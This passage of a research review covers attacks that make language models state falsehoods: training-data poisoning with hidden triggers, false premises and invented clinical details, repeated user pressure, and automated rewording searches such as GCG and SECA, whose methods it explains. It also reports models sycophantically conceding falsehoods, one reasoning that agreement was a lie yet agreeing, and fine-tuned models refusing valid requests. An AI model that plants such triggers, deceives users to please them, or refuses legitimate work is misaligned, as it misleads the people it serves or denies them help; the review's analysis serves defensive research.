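Earlier research concentrated on triggers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who contributes a few examples to a dataset open to public submissions. They planted 100 negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" and were labelled positive among roughly 5,000 examples. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on this data misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, on tasks it had never trained on. Its accuracy on other text did not change.

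The attack also worked when the labels were correct. With 100 poisoned examples that were all genuinely positive, the model still misclassified 55.6% of the negative texts, so checking the labels would not have stopped the attack. As with unfamiliar facts, the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the rest of the data. After two passes over the training data instead of ten, the attack with wrong labels succeeded only 21.4% of the time.

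Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment, but not in another by the same team, in which the trigger made models produce useless output on any task. In that second experiment, the score fell by 36.9 points in the smallest model (770 million parameters) and by 25.0 in the largest (11 billion). Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested whether larger models are easier to poison, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They poisoned up to 2% of 5,000 examples to make models comply with harmful requests, to show political bias, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

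Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite and the evidence for the trigger was inconclusive. Yang and colleagues found similar dose curves for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. None of these studies measured how often a model states false facts, so they do not show that larger models learn to fabricate more easily.

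### How clean data can strengthen poison

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding clean examples left the poison's effect unchanged. *Homeopathic Learning* describes cases in which clean examples make the poison work. In the experiment with the name Michael, the training data contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B that was instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. The clean examples were similar lists for other users, written without that instruction. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the lists and asked it ordinary questions.

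| Training examples | German answers when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned | 4.0% at most |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean | 72.0% |

Prompts with other names never produced German. The 5,000 poisoned lists alone still had no effect after as many training steps as the mixture received, so longer training does not explain the result. In a training set of fixed size, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were poisoned.

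Hidden signals in number lists work only between copies of the same model, but the effect does not depend on them. In another test, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird with names that had gone out of use since 1838. With 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B answered general questions in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names for other users, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%. (The judge model was lenient, so the increase is more reliable than the exact rates.)

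The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each one contains both the task, such as listing numbers, and the trigger, so either could account for the unusual behaviour. The task is more prominent, so training links the behaviour mostly to the task. An ordinary question does not involve listing numbers, so it does not produce the behaviour. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only feature that predicts the behaviour.

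A simple regression model expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where L is the strength of the behaviour when the trigger appears, P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones gives 76%, while unrelated ones (q = 0) leave it at 3%.

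The researchers chose the formula's constants for illustration, so its match with the observed 72% is not independent evidence. The formula's value also rises smoothly with P, whereas the behaviour in the experiment appeared only above a fairly sharp minimum. The formula's prediction about similarity was correct, however. The German answers disappeared when general instruction data replaced the clean number lists.

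Clean data has different effects in different studies, partly because only some attacks use a trigger. In the medical attack, clean and poisoned examples answered the same kinds of request with no trigger to tell them apart, so each clean answer worked directly against the poison. When a trigger marks the poisoned examples, clean ones can teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. Some poisons fit neither pattern neatly. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, reports an attack that depends on the poisoned share of the data. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The results could also be equal because both amounts of poison were more than enough.

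*Homeopathic Learning* did not measure hallucination. It tested for German, the 19th-century persona, other kinds of misaligned answer, a preference for owls and errors by a small image classifier. The experiments used only small models and fine-tuning. Whether clean data can turn a harmless-looking set of examples into a trigger for false facts is therefore untested, but the explanation does not depend on which behaviour the poison carries.

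If it does carry over, a developer could fine-tune a model on a suspect dataset, find no rise in false answers, and then create the trigger by mixing that dataset with clean data. Scoring each example separately, for instance by projecting it onto a hallucination vector, would also miss this risk. It would be safer to train on the full mixture and compare the model's answers to prompts with and without each source's distinctive names or templates.

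## False premises, planted details and repeated pressure in prompts

The simplest attack is a prompt that contains a false premise, an untrue claim treated as settled. The model then builds its answer on that claim. The attack requires no access to training data or weights and no search for special wording, and the person typing the prompt may not know the claim is false.

To resist a false claim in a prompt, a model has to identify it as something to check, check it against its training or the rest of the prompt, and then contradict the user. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models for the location of an event they had made up, the "Delta Air train crash". Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. The question was only about the location, so a model that answers only that question never checks whether the crash happened.

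A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may need a source to consult, but a source won't help a model that recognises the error in a prompt and agrees anyway.

### Invented details in clinical cases

The best-known test of this attack, reported in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), used 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Physicians checked the cases. One of the invented tests was "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*.

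The cases came in short and long versions with the same medical content. Six models answered them under three conditions: default settings, a warning in the prompt, and temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. This produced 5,400 answers (300 × 6 × 3), so the 300 cases probably include both versions.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. That range must exclude answers given with the warning, because GPT-4o, the best of the six models, had a rate of 23% with it.

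A one-line warning to the model that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, senior researcher Eyal Klang says the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the average rate fell by only a third.

Temperature made no significant difference, which suggests that accepting the invented detail is often the model's most probable response rather than an accident of random sampling. Hallucinations were slightly more likely in the short cases.

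*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o in the 2025 study of six models. The two figures may not be comparable, because the six-model study did not count responses that adopted the detail without elaborating on it.

The effect of a warning on GPT-5 is clearer, because the same model was tested with and without it. One cautionary prompt reduced the rate from 65% to 7.67%. GPT-5 could therefore usually avoid the error, but often didn't without the warning. The warning may also have made it treat every detail in the case as suspect. Adding real but rare tests to the cases would show which explanation is right.

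*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes the six-model study as unlike real-world use because the misrepresentation was intentional. This is a fair criticism, since doctors rarely type the names of diseases that don't exist, although a dictation error could produce one. The study's rates show how models handle an unfamiliar term, but they don't measure how often a clinic would receive a false answer.

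### Obeying the user or making things up

A model that accepts what a user says could be described as obeying rather than hallucinating. Users usually know their own circumstances better than the model does, and an assistant that questioned every line of a medical note would be useless. If a note reports raised neurostatin, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the note.

Elaboration is harder to excuse than adoption, because a model that explains what raised neurostatin means for the patient's prognosis adds claims supported by neither the note nor outside evidence. Counting only elaboration therefore avoids the objection to counting adoption.

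Jung and Gonen applied the same principle on a much larger scale. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 terms, events and titles, and kept only those with no exact match in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about them is a hallucination by definition. In a later web search, 4.6% of the names tested appeared to exist, but removing them did not change the findings.

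When asked about invented technical terms, six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a term existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. The table shows these results and some from other models.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
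| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely confirms that an invented term exists when asked directly, but it supplies a meaning for four in ten such terms when asked to define them. It seems able to check a term but often fails to do so when the question assumes the term is real. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, hallucinates less when asked for a date than when asked whether the term exists. The low rates for Llama and Qwen 3 8B may also partly reflect general caution, because both decline to answer relatively often about real, common concepts.

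The rates leave out some falsehoods, because a model can correctly decline a question and then invent something else. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers that counted as abstentions and found false information about related subjects in 17.2% of them.

Including answerable questions in a false-premise test helps show whether a model recognizes false premises or just refuses often. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. The model confidently made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions and abstained on the other 30.9%. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. Gemma and Llama models of similar size made up answers less often, by 42.7 and 56.4 percentage points respectively.

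Programming questions produce even higher rates. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 17 models fabricated material on 94% of prompts about non-existent packages in npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and on 33% of prompts about non-existent Java functions. The rates for the largest models were lower, at 87% for npm packages and 15% for Java functions. In the earlier test of ordinary coding prompts, invented packages made up 3.6–5.0% of package mentions. The two studies count differently, but it clearly matters whether the prompt supplies the false name.

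Nearly half of these errors would cause a failure when the programmer installs, imports or compiles the code. In another 43%, the code would run normally, and the only sign of the error would be a false claim.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found almost no problem of this kind. Five models never invented an answer in 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the prompt. They agreed with a stated false premise in at most 8.3% of responses under any condition, and usually in 3% or less. The rates were probably lower because these questions concerned information in the prompt itself. A model can check a claim against the prompt more easily than against its memory, because failing to recall a disease does not prove that the disease is imaginary.

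### False claims in clinical prose

Researchers can also answer the obedience objection by telling the model to look for errors. Omar and Klang's team did this in a 2026 study of 20 models, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so a model that accepted a falsehood was failing at its task.

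The falsehoods came from three sources. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, selected 140 examples of health misinformation from online forums, and validated simulated cases. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.

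Overall, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives acceptance rates of 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the forum posts.

Klang concludes that wording affects these models more than whether a claim is correct. The comparison between notes and posts is weak evidence for that, because the two contain different falsehoods. Training data probably includes many rebuttals of popular health myths, but it can't include rebuttals of a recommendation that two physicians had just made up. Professional style alone also cannot explain the 46.1%, because the simulated cases were clinical text written by physicians too, and the models accepted few of their falsehoods.

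Stronger evidence comes from prompts that presented the same claim in different ways. Adding that a senior clinician had confirmed the claim raised acceptance, as did warning of serious consequences if it was ignored. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. The models may have learned to associate appeals to popularity with misinformation.

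Larger models generally accepted fewer of the falsehoods. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the claims, whereas it had elaborated on 53% of the invented details in the earlier study. The two studies used different falsehoods, which may account for some of the gap. Another possible explanation is that the 2026 prompt told the model to look for false information, which is consistent with the large effect of the one-line warning.

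### Requests that contradict known facts

A model may write falsehoods even when it knows enough to reject them. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of names for the same drug. For example, a user might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier tests showed that all five models could match such names almost perfectly.

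GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Even Llama 3 70B, the most resistant, rejected only 21. The models could match the names, so their main failure was not using that knowledge to challenge the requests.

Telling the models they were allowed to refuse raised rejections to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts about the drugs, each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. This second hint has limited practical use because its writer must already know which fact the request gets wrong.

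Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. For requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. The training carried over to other subjects, such as writers and their pseudonyms.

Fine-tuning also made the models refuse more legitimate requests. Afterward, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues say that fine-tuning did not cause over-rejection, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious problem in everyday use. The sample is too small for a precise estimate of the refusal rate.

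*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak premise checking degrades ordinary question answering. A model that checks premises poorly may "correct" users who were right.

Chen and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from simple compliance because the models had the knowledge to recognise that the premise was false. Still, the objection that the models were only obeying the user applies more strongly to their test than to one based on invented diseases, since the user asked for an argument and the model supplied one. The text is a hallucination in the sense used here because it states a falsehood as fact. It would not be one if the user had asked for a line of dialogue or an example of a bad argument.

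### Repeated disagreement

A model that corrects a false premise at first may give in when the user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In an early experiment by Laban and colleagues in 2024, models changed about 46% of their answers when asked whether they were sure, and accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). The drop in accuracy was smaller than the share of changed answers because a model can also change a wrong answer to a right one, or to another wrong one.

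Stating a specific wrong answer can change a model's answer more often than an objection with no content. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the two on multiple-choice questions. Empty objections changed 10.7% of Mistral-7B's answers and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's, the lowest rate of any condition for each model. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, at 38.6% for an empty objection and 32.8% for one stated wrong opinion. Repeating the wrong opinion over several rounds raised the rate for all three models. An answer was counted as changed if at least one of the wrong opinions tried on that question changed it, so the rates for stated opinions are higher than a single attempt would give.

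Confident users also changed models' answers about medical images. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes the EchoBench test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 59.15%. Posing as a senior physician worked best, as in the study of discharge notes. Medical models such as LLaVA-Med gave in more than 95% of the time, though some of those failures occurred because the models couldn't follow instructions.

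Recent commercial models handle false premises well at first but give in under repeated pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions containing false premises, then had Claude Sonnet 5 play a user who refused to accept the correction and responded to each answer with a new one-sentence argument, for up to 25 turns. A model failed if it asserted the false premise as a general truth in its own voice. Soft concessions and conditional statements did not count as failures.

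| Model | Failed at the first answer | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 93% | 97% |

The first column counts answers that did not state the correct fact, and the later columns also include these answers. The strict rule for failure largely answers the objection that models are only obeying the user, because a model could go along with the user without asserting the falsehood itself.

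Each conversation ended at the first failure, so these are rates per conversation rather than per answer, and the final column resembles the best-of-K rates used for other attacks. An average risk of about 4% per turn after the first answer would produce GPT-5.6 Terra's 65%. Few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns, although an attacker might.

The kind of argument matters as well as persistence. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts, the share of questions on which DeepSeek V4 Pro failed within five turns fell from 50% to 20%. Arguments that respond to the model's last answer are evidently more effective than prepared ones.

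Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own score. A human labelled 50 turns from the false-premise conversations, half of them turns the judge had marked as failures, and agreed with the judge on 43 (86%). If all seven disagreements were false alarms, more than a quarter of the recorded failures would be wrong, but most of the rise over 25 turns would remain.

Three of the commercial models show some of their reasoning, which indicates where they fail. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, but on the twelfth turn it agreed that the lights weigh cars. In its reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its answer. The correct fact appeared in the reasoning for 83% of DeepSeek's failures. Among failures where the other two models produced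 reasoning, the figure was 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these failures therefore came at the last step, when the model had to contradict the user.

Models weakened their position on 44.3% of turns after an emotional appeal, compared with 21.6% after plain disagreement. This does not prove that emotion caused the difference, because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening.

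A good test must also allow a model to change its answer for good reasons. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise an earlier benchmark for treating every changed answer as sycophancy, and describe the conversations in *SPINE* as nearly continuous cross-examination. Their benchmark distinguishes giving in to pressure from updating on new evidence, and scores empathy separately. In each conversation, a simulated user sends five messages, which might repeat a request or mention a personal experience.

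Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models and found that the models either gave in or, when told to put accuracy first, responded coldly and dismissively. The reported failure rates would overstate the problem in ordinary conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a test model failed.

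## Searching for rewordings that make a model answer falsely

A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and falsely in another, even when neither wording contains a falsehood. An attacker can search automatically for a wording that gets a false answer. Early searches produced strings of nonsense. Newer ones produce questions that an ordinary user might type, but it is hard to be sure that the new question means the same as the original.

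### Nonsense prompts

Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, searched for prompts that made a model state a falsehood chosen in advance, such as the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. They collected common-knowledge questions that the models answered correctly, then made each answer false by changing its subject, verb or object. The search replaced tokens in a prompt with others that made the false answer more probable.

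The search needs the model's weights. Each token has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. From the weights, the attacker can calculate a gradient g, which shows how changes to an embedding would affect the log-probability of the false answer. The estimated gain from swapping one token for another is

(new embedding − old embedding) · g.

The search lists the most promising swaps for each position, tries a random sample of them one at a time, keeps the best resulting prompt and repeats.

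When the search started from the real question and replaced only some of its tokens, it succeeded on 92.3% of questions with Vicuna-7B and 53.8% with Llama 2 7B. When it started from random tokens, the final prompts were meaningless to a person, but they still produced the chosen falsehood on 80.8% of questions with Vicuna and 30.8% with Llama 2. Lengthening the random prompts from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama 2's rate to 65.4%. All these rates are multiples of 1/26, so the test probably had only 26 questions, or a small multiple of that. If it had 26, Llama 2's increase was from eight questions to 17.

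Yao and colleagues intended the partly altered questions to keep their meaning, but they enforced this only by limiting how many tokens could be replaced. In one published example, "when" became "where". In others, the search inserted part of the target false answer. The altered question about the founder of Apple contains "Barry", and the false answer is Barry Diller. Such prompts resemble prompts with planted details more than they resemble rewordings.

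The paper concludes that hallucination is a fundamental characteristic of language models, and supports this with a theorem about attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. According to the theorem, a suitable change to the input can produce any output. The proof changes every token's embedding into that of the desired token. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical values is that same value. This amounts to replacing the entire prompt with the word the attacker wants, so the proof does not show that a small change to a question can make a model answer falsely.

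A simple filter could catch some of these prompts. Vicuna-7B's prediction of the first word of its answer was usually more uncertain under attack. Refusing to answer when that uncertainty exceeded a threshold blocked 61.5% of the partly altered questions, 46.1% of the nonsense prompts, and none of the original questions.

### Which altered questions are fair tests

Also in 2023, *Automatic Hallucination Assessment for Aligned Large Language Models via Transferable Adversarial Attacks* introduced AutoDebug, which uses a language model to turn test questions into readable new ones. The researchers started with examples that models had answered faithfully, drawn from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. In the new versions, the information in the prompt either conflicted with what the model had learned in training or was more complex. People could still answer the questions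 well, but the accuracy of several models, including GPT-4, fell markedly. Questions that AutoDebug generated with ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of every model tested.

AutoDebug changes the information as well as the wording, so it cannot show whether wording alone misleads a model. The drop in accuracy may also include cases where the model declined to answer. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) focused on language instead, using an attack that builds linguistic nuances into a query.

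Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *SECA* that most earlier attacks reveal little about ordinary use. Some attacks use gibberish, which users rarely type. Others tell the model to answer falsely, so it is following instructions when it does. Others change the question itself, so a different answer may be correct.

A small edit can turn a question into a different one. If the original asks for p in 24 = 2p, the answer is 12. Changing the equation to 24 = 3p makes the answer 8, and asking for 2p in the original equation makes it 24. Both versions look similar to the original, so a similarity test could accept them. SECA (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks) instead requires the reworded question to have the same meaning and the same correct answer as the original.

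In one successful attack, the reworded question asked which number gives 24 when doubled. The model had answered the original correctly, but now it chose 8 and explained that 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8.

### How SECA searches

SECA works on multiple-choice questions. For each one, the researchers choose as their target the wrong option that the model considers most likely. The search then looks for a wording x that solves this problem:

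maximise ln P(wrong option | x), provided that x means the same as the original question and is coherent.

The search needs the probability of the wrong option's letter, but not the model's weights. Some companies provide such probabilities to paying customers, so the attack can also work on closed models.

The search uses two models besides the one under attack. GPT-4.1-Nano proposes rewordings, and the more expensive GPT-4.1-Mini checks their meaning. The checker receives the original question, the new one, the answer options and the correct answer. It accepts the new question only if each version implies the other, nothing important has been added or left out, and the meaning and correct answer are unchanged. The search includes no coherence check, because Liang and colleagues assume that anything GPT-4.1-Nano writes is coherent.

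The search keeps three candidate wordings at a time, which at the start are three copies of the original question. In each round, the proposing model writes three rewordings of each candidate, or nine in total. Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, the correct option is Jupiter and the target is Saturn. With invented numbers, one round might go like this:

| Wording | Probability of "Saturn" | Meaning check | Kept for next round? |
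|---|---|---|---|
| Best current candidate | 4% | Passed earlier | Yes |
| Two other current candidates | 3% and 2% | Passed earlier | No |
| New wording A | 12% | Fails: asks about the shortest year | No |
| New wording B | 9% | Passes | Yes |
| New wording C | 7% | Fails: adds that the planet has bright rings | No |
| New wording D | 6% | Passes | Yes |
| Five other new wordings | 4% or less | Not checked | No |

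The highest probability of the wrong answer rises from 4% to 9%, or from about −3.2 to −2.4 on the log scale. The search sends a new wording to the checker only if it beats the best current candidate, which saves money. It never replaces its best candidate with a worse one, so the highest probability never falls.

The search can run for up to 30 rounds, trying up to 270 rewordings of each question. It is meant to stop early if the log-probability exceeds a threshold. The published threshold is 1.0, but a log-probability cannot be above zero, so every search presumably ran for all 30 rounds. Each attack took about two minutes.

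### How often the rewordings worked

Liang and colleagues selected 347 MMLU questions, on 16 subjects, for which all seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability. They sampled up to 30 answers to each original question and to its most effective rewording. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1, the judge model, classed its explanation as false or unfaithful.

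The table shows how often at least one of 30 answers met this test. It includes a third method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to the question and swaps them much as the search by Yao and colleagues does. According to an appendix, the comparison with GCG used sets of 218 questions instead of all 347.

| Model | Original question | SECA rewording | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
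| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

The original questions got the same number of tries as the reworded ones, so repetition alone does not explain SECA's higher rates. Repetition does explain why the Llama models failed so often on questions they were counted as answering correctly. A model counted as correct if the right option was its most probable choice, but it could still choose another option when the researchers sampled its answers.

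GCG is a poor benchmark for SECA because it did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. Liang and colleagues explain that the added gibberish made the target answer much less likely at the start, and the search never fully reversed this drop. They gave GCG 300 steps with 32 candidates each. A token-level attack with a better starting point or a wider search might have done better, so the comparison does not show that natural wording is more effective than gibberish.

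Results for single answers give a better idea of the risk per question. The next table shows averages of the rates that Liang and colleagues published for each of the 16 subjects. All subjects count equally, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

| Model | False on one answer: original → reworded | False on any of 30: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4% → 23% | 47% → 81% |
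| Llama-3-8B | 7% → 29% | 56% → 83% |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1% → 6% | 11% → 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1% → 17% | 7% → 33% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | under 1% → 13% | 2% → 28% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1% → 18% | 1% → 28% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | under 1% → 25% | 5% → 35% |

GPT-4o-Mini answered the reworded questions falsely 18% of the time. These failures all came from 28% of the original questions, on which the attack worked about two times in three. The other questions produced no false answers in 30 tries each. The Llama models' errors were spread over more questions and depended more on chance.

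The probability of the wrong answer can increase greatly and still be small. For GPT-4o-Mini, the log probability rose by an average of about 8.2, which multiplies the probability by more than 3,000. A one-in-a-million chance multiplied by 3,000 is still only 0.3%.

In a smaller test on about 100 of the questions, rewording raised GPT-4's rate of false single answers from about 1% to 29%, despite the model's size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none reasons before answering.

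### Whether ordinary rewordings would do the same

Liang explains on a University of Pennsylvania website that a model whose answer depends on how a question is phrased may be unreliable in medicine, finance, education or law. The experiment supports this concern, but it cannot measure how often an ordinary rewording causes an error, because SECA picks the most damaging of up to 270 versions of a question and a user types only one.

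The experiment did not include randomly chosen rewordings as a control. These would probably also have lowered accuracy, because the researchers selected questions that every model had answered correctly in their original wording. That wording may have happened to suit the models, and a new one would not have the same advantage. The models may also have seen the MMLU questions in training, since the benchmark has been public for years. If they partly relied on recognising the exact text, any rewording would make the questions harder.

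Random rewordings would also help to explain why the attack works. The successful prompts were generally longer than the original questions and used more varied vocabulary, which Liang and colleagues suggest may obscure the question's meaning. However, they had told the proposing model to write in styles such as "creative", "sophisticated" and "linguistically rich", so the unsuccessful rewordings were probably longer and more varied too. Comparing only the successful ones with the originals therefore cannot show that length or vocabulary caused the errors.

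### Whether the questions kept their meaning

Liang and colleagues report a meaning error of zero for SECA's prompts on all three models in the comparison with GCG. But GPT-4.1-Mini both filtered the prompts and measured these errors. Every prompt had already passed its check, so a score close to zero was guaranteed.

Better evidence comes from comparing the checker's decisions with those of two human annotators on a sample of question pairs. The checker accepted every rewording that the annotators considered equivalent, but also some that they rejected. Its precision, the share of accepted rewordings that a person also accepted, was 0.77 according to one annotator and 0.68 according to the other. The published scores are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. One annotator would have rejected seven of those 31 and the other ten.

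Between a quarter and a third of the rewordings that passed the check may therefore have changed the question. The changes can be subtle. One published series of candidates begins by asking for the wild progenitor of maize. The final version drops "wild", which was a useful clue, and misleadingly asks about a "historical" plant, though a person could still guess the intended answer.

The share could be higher among the prompts that SECA finally selects. The search favours wordings that make the wrong answer more likely, and changing the meaning is one way to do that. Suppose a quarter of the accepted rewordings have changed meaning, and each of these is three times as likely as a valid one to be the final choice. Changed questions would then make up half of the final prompts:

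(0.25 × 3) / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.5.

The effect on SECA's main results depends on the share of final prompts that are invalid. If SECA had to return to the original question whenever an annotator rejected its rewording, and valid and invalid rewordings were equally effective, its gains would scale with the checker's precision, falling from 18 to 32 points to roughly 12 to 25. If half the final prompts were invalid, the gains would be 9 to 16 points, and smaller still if invalid prompts were more effective than valid ones.

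The concern is greatest for models such as GPT-4o-Mini, which failed repeatedly on a minority of questions. A rewording that changed the correct answer would produce this pattern, because a competent model would consistently choose the option marked as wrong.

The judge, GPT-4.1, offers some protection against this because it read the reworded question and the model's answer without an answer key. If the rewording had made the supposedly wrong option right, the judge should have found nothing false in the explanation, and the attack would not have counted. Ambiguous questions are harder to exclude, since the model and the judge could each use a different reasonable interpretation. The judge's precision was 0.90 according to one annotator, so its errors are probably a smaller problem than the checker's.

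Some of SECA's effect is almost certainly real. The question about doubling a number has only one reasonable interpretation, and the model got the arithmetic wrong. It is unclear how many of SECA's successes are like this one.

A stronger test would ask people who had not seen the original questions to answer the final reworded ones. If they still chose the right option, the error would clearly be the model's. The AutoDebug study gave its altered questions to people for this reason. The test would need to focus on successful attacks, because a random sample of rewordings would not show whether the search tends to select invalid ones.

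### Free-form answers and reasoning models

The format of SECA's questions also makes models easier to mislead. Each prompt ends by asking for the correct option, so the model has to give a letter before explaining its answer. Once it has written the wrong letter, it tends to justify that choice in its explanation, which is why the researchers targeted the letter. In the example about doubling, a model that worked through the sum before choosing might not have answered 8.

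SECA does not work directly on models that reason first, because their reasoning varies in length, which makes the position of the answer's letter unpredictable. Free-form answers pose a similar difficulty, since the same falsehood can be worded in many ways. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts the method to open-ended answers. One version does not use the model's output probabilities. In each round, a judge model scores the answers for hallucination, and the search keeps the valid rewording with the highest score.

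This lets anyone who can use the model run the attack, but it gives the search less information. The judge's scores are whole numbers, so two wordings that both produce correct answers may receive the same score. The search also depends more on the judge, because it will favour answers that the judge wrongly scores as false.

*REALISTA* (2026) introduces a different way to search. SECA can only choose among complete rewordings that another model has written. REALISTA also starts with valid rewordings, but it treats each one as a direction in which to move the question's internal representation. It can then take part of one edit and combine it with parts of others:

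new representation = original + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here, each d is the direction of one valid edit, and each w controls how much of that edit to apply. The search adjusts the weights to make a hallucination more likely, then turns the result back into text. Because the weights can take any value, a short list of edits gives many more possible questions than there are edits. Earlier attacks that searched such spaces freely often produced text that was no longer a valid rewording. Restricting the search to combinations of valid edits is meant to prevent this.

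REALISTA matched or outperformed earlier attacks that use realistic prompts on open models. It also succeeded against large reasoning models that gave free-form answers, where those attacks failed. This is evidence that SECA's results do not depend entirely on making a model choose a letter before it thinks. According to the *REALISTA* lay summary, the method also exposed hallucinations in commercial models.

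However, edits that each preserve a question's meaning can change it when combined. For example, in a question asking which drug "is not safe" in pregnancy, one edit could change the phrase to "is unsafe" and another to "fails to be safe". Both keep the meaning, but combining them could produce "fails to be unsafe", which asks for the opposite. Checking each edit separately would miss this, so the final question also needs a check, preferably by a person who has not seen the original.

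## Attacks on models that answer from supplied documents

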